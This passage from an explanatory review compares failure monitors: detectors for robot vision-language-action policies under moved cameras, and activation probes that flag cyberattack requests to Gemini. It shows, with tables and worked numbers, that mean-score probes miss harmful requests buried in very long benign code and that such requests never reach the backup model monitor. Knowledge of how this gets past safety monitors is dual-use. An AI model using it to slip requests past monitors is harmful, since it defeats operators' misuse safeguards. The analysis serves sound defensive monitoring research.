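In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combined the Mahalanobis distance of the VLA's final features with the agreement between consecutive plans, raising an alarm if either signal passed its threshold. They tested the combination on LIBERO-Plus, whose seven kinds of change include moved cameras. The table shows the average area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a monitor catches more failures with fewer false alarms.

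| Policy | Feature distance | Agreement between plans | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| π0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The two rows aren't directly comparable, because this measure also depends on how often each policy fails. Agreement between plans was the more accurate signal for both policies, but feature distance usually gave an earlier warning. The main results are grouped by task rather than by kind of change, so they don't show how well either signal worked with moved cameras.

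The two signals would probably respond differently to a moved camera. Fei and colleagues found that camera changes made VLAs misjudge where the target object was. A robot that reaches smoothly for the wrong place may have plans that agree with each other, so the second signal would not detect the error until the robot began to hesitate or jerk. Feature distance could respond to the new view at once, but it could also respond when the robot was about to succeed. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that novelty alone is not enough to predict failure.

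### Probes on short and long inputs

The largest losses come from a third kind of monitor, which has nothing to do with cameras. A probe is a small classifier that scores a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in the inputs to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe works as follows:

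1. The language model divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of activations for each.
2. The probe calculates a weighted sum of each list, which gives one score per token.
3. It averages the token scores.
4. It raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold.

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short inputs, then tested them on long inputs made by adding ordinary computer code to a short request. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each probe in the table used one threshold for all the tests.

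| Probe | Harmful requests missed, short (%) | Harmful requests missed, long (%) | False alarms, short (%) | False alarms, long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Highest token scores | 9.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 82.1 |
| Highest average in a short window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Attention, with long training inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

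An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The probe in the third row uses the highest token scores instead of an average. The probe in the fourth row averages the scores within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

The same change in length made some probes miss harmful requests and another raise false alarms. A simplified calculation shows how the misses happen. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 2, each token of ordinary code scores −1 and the threshold is 0. The request alone averages 2 and sets off the alarm. When 900,000 tokens of code surround it, the average falls to almost −1 and the probe misses it.

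The highest token score would still be 2, so a probe that uses the maximum catches the request. But such a probe is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long harmless text, because any one token can trigger it. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a 1,000-token text causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token text does so 59% of the time. A second version of the highest-score probe had a false-alarm rate of only 7.8% on long inputs, so the design details also matter.

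Training on long inputs removed most of the loss but required 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The window method achieved a similar result using only short inputs. A design change can sometimes replace data from the new conditions, as with the camera-robust policies in an earlier section.

The monitor's measured test-shift gap is very large. Kramár and colleagues did not report a probe trained only on long inputs and tested on short ones, so we can't tell from this result whether the loss is larger in one direction. The cause is also specific to text, since a new camera angle doesn't hide a failure among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens.

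### Whether a monitor shares the system's blind spots

Many monitors use the same pretrained features as the system they monitor. If two situations produce identical features, no monitor that relies only on those features can distinguish them.

The overhead camera in the section on robot policies is an extreme example. After the camera slid 5 cm along the table, the cup appeared where a cup 5 cm closer to the robot would have appeared before the move. If nothing else in the picture shows the camera's position, the image looks like an ordinary training image, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not flag it. A monitor would need other evidence, such as a mismatch between the gripper's position in the picture and its position according to the joint sensors.

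Most camera movements also change the perspective or the background, and the opposing argument is stronger in those cases. Features often reflect differences that don't affect the system's output. Seligmann and colleagues point out that a VLA's last layer learns to discard some of the information in the features it receives. A monitor can still use that information. In the *SAFE* experiments, a plot of one VLA's features showed that failing attempts from different tasks clustered in the same region. In one attempt, the features entered that region after the robot dropped a pot.

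The probe results support the same argument. The attention probe and the window probe trained on the same short inputs and received activations from the same language model, but the attention probe missed 87.9% of long harmful requests while the window probe missed 3.0%. The activations must have contained the information needed to detect these requests, so the failure was in the attention probe and not in the language model's features.

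Pretrained models rarely agree on which views are unstable, except for accidental views. A monitor built on a different pretrained model's features might therefore flag views that the monitored model handles well and miss views that it handles poorly. The monitored model's own features may be better for detecting the views it handles poorly.

A language model can also serve as a second monitor. Kramár and colleagues passed the roughly 8% of inputs on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to classify them. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone. But the second monitor can't correct errors on inputs it never receives. In the calculation above, the simple average for a long harmful request is far below the threshold, so the probe would classify the request as harmless with high confidence and not pass it on. The second monitor can also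 be worse at detecting long harmful requests. When each model classified every input itself, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of long harmful requests, while the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4% of them, compared with 11.4% of short ones.

A robot can fail even when nothing about the scene or its movements is unfamiliar. If it has learned the wrong goal, it may move smoothly towards the usual object, whatever the instruction says. Seligmann and colleagues list ignored instructions among the failures their monitor can miss. To catch these, a monitor has to compare the robot's actions with its instructions, which is closer to what the vision-language model in Sentinel does.

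### Testing monitors in both directions

None of these studies trains a monitor on one set of camera positions, tests it on another and then swaps the two, so they don't show whether the viewpoint asymmetry reported by Newell and Deng occurs in monitors. The analogy is also imperfect because Newell and Deng changed the pretraining data, while these studies change the conditions after the monitor is trained.

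There is some reason to expect detectors of unfamiliar images to make a different kind of error when moved from a fixed camera to a varying one than when moved the other way. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 in successful attempts, with a standard deviation of 1 when the camera is fixed and 3 when its position varies. A failure with the fixed camera raises the feature by 4. Each detector sets its limits so that 1% of the successful attempts in its own training data fall outside them.

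| Detector trained with | Tested with | False alarms (%) | Failures caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | Fixed camera | 1 | 92 |
| Fixed camera | Varied cameras | 39 | – |
| Varied cameras | Fixed camera | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The detector trained with a fixed camera raises far too many alarms when the camera varies. The one trained with varied cameras has such wide limits that it misses almost every failure with the fixed camera. Varied training views, which seem fairly safe for a classifier, could therefore make this kind of monitor less sensitive. Real detectors use many features, and some features that hardly depend on the camera may reveal a failure, so the loss of sensitivity could be much smaller. A predictor trained on labelled successes and failures could also learn which features to ignore.

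Researchers could test this in a simulator with equal numbers of attempts from fixed and varied cameras. They would need to keep each threshold unchanged and report false alarms and missed failures separately, since a single accuracy figure could hide opposite errors. They should also use a policy that often succeeds from both sets of camera positions. If it nearly always failed from new positions, a detector that responded only to the new view would appear to predict failure very well.
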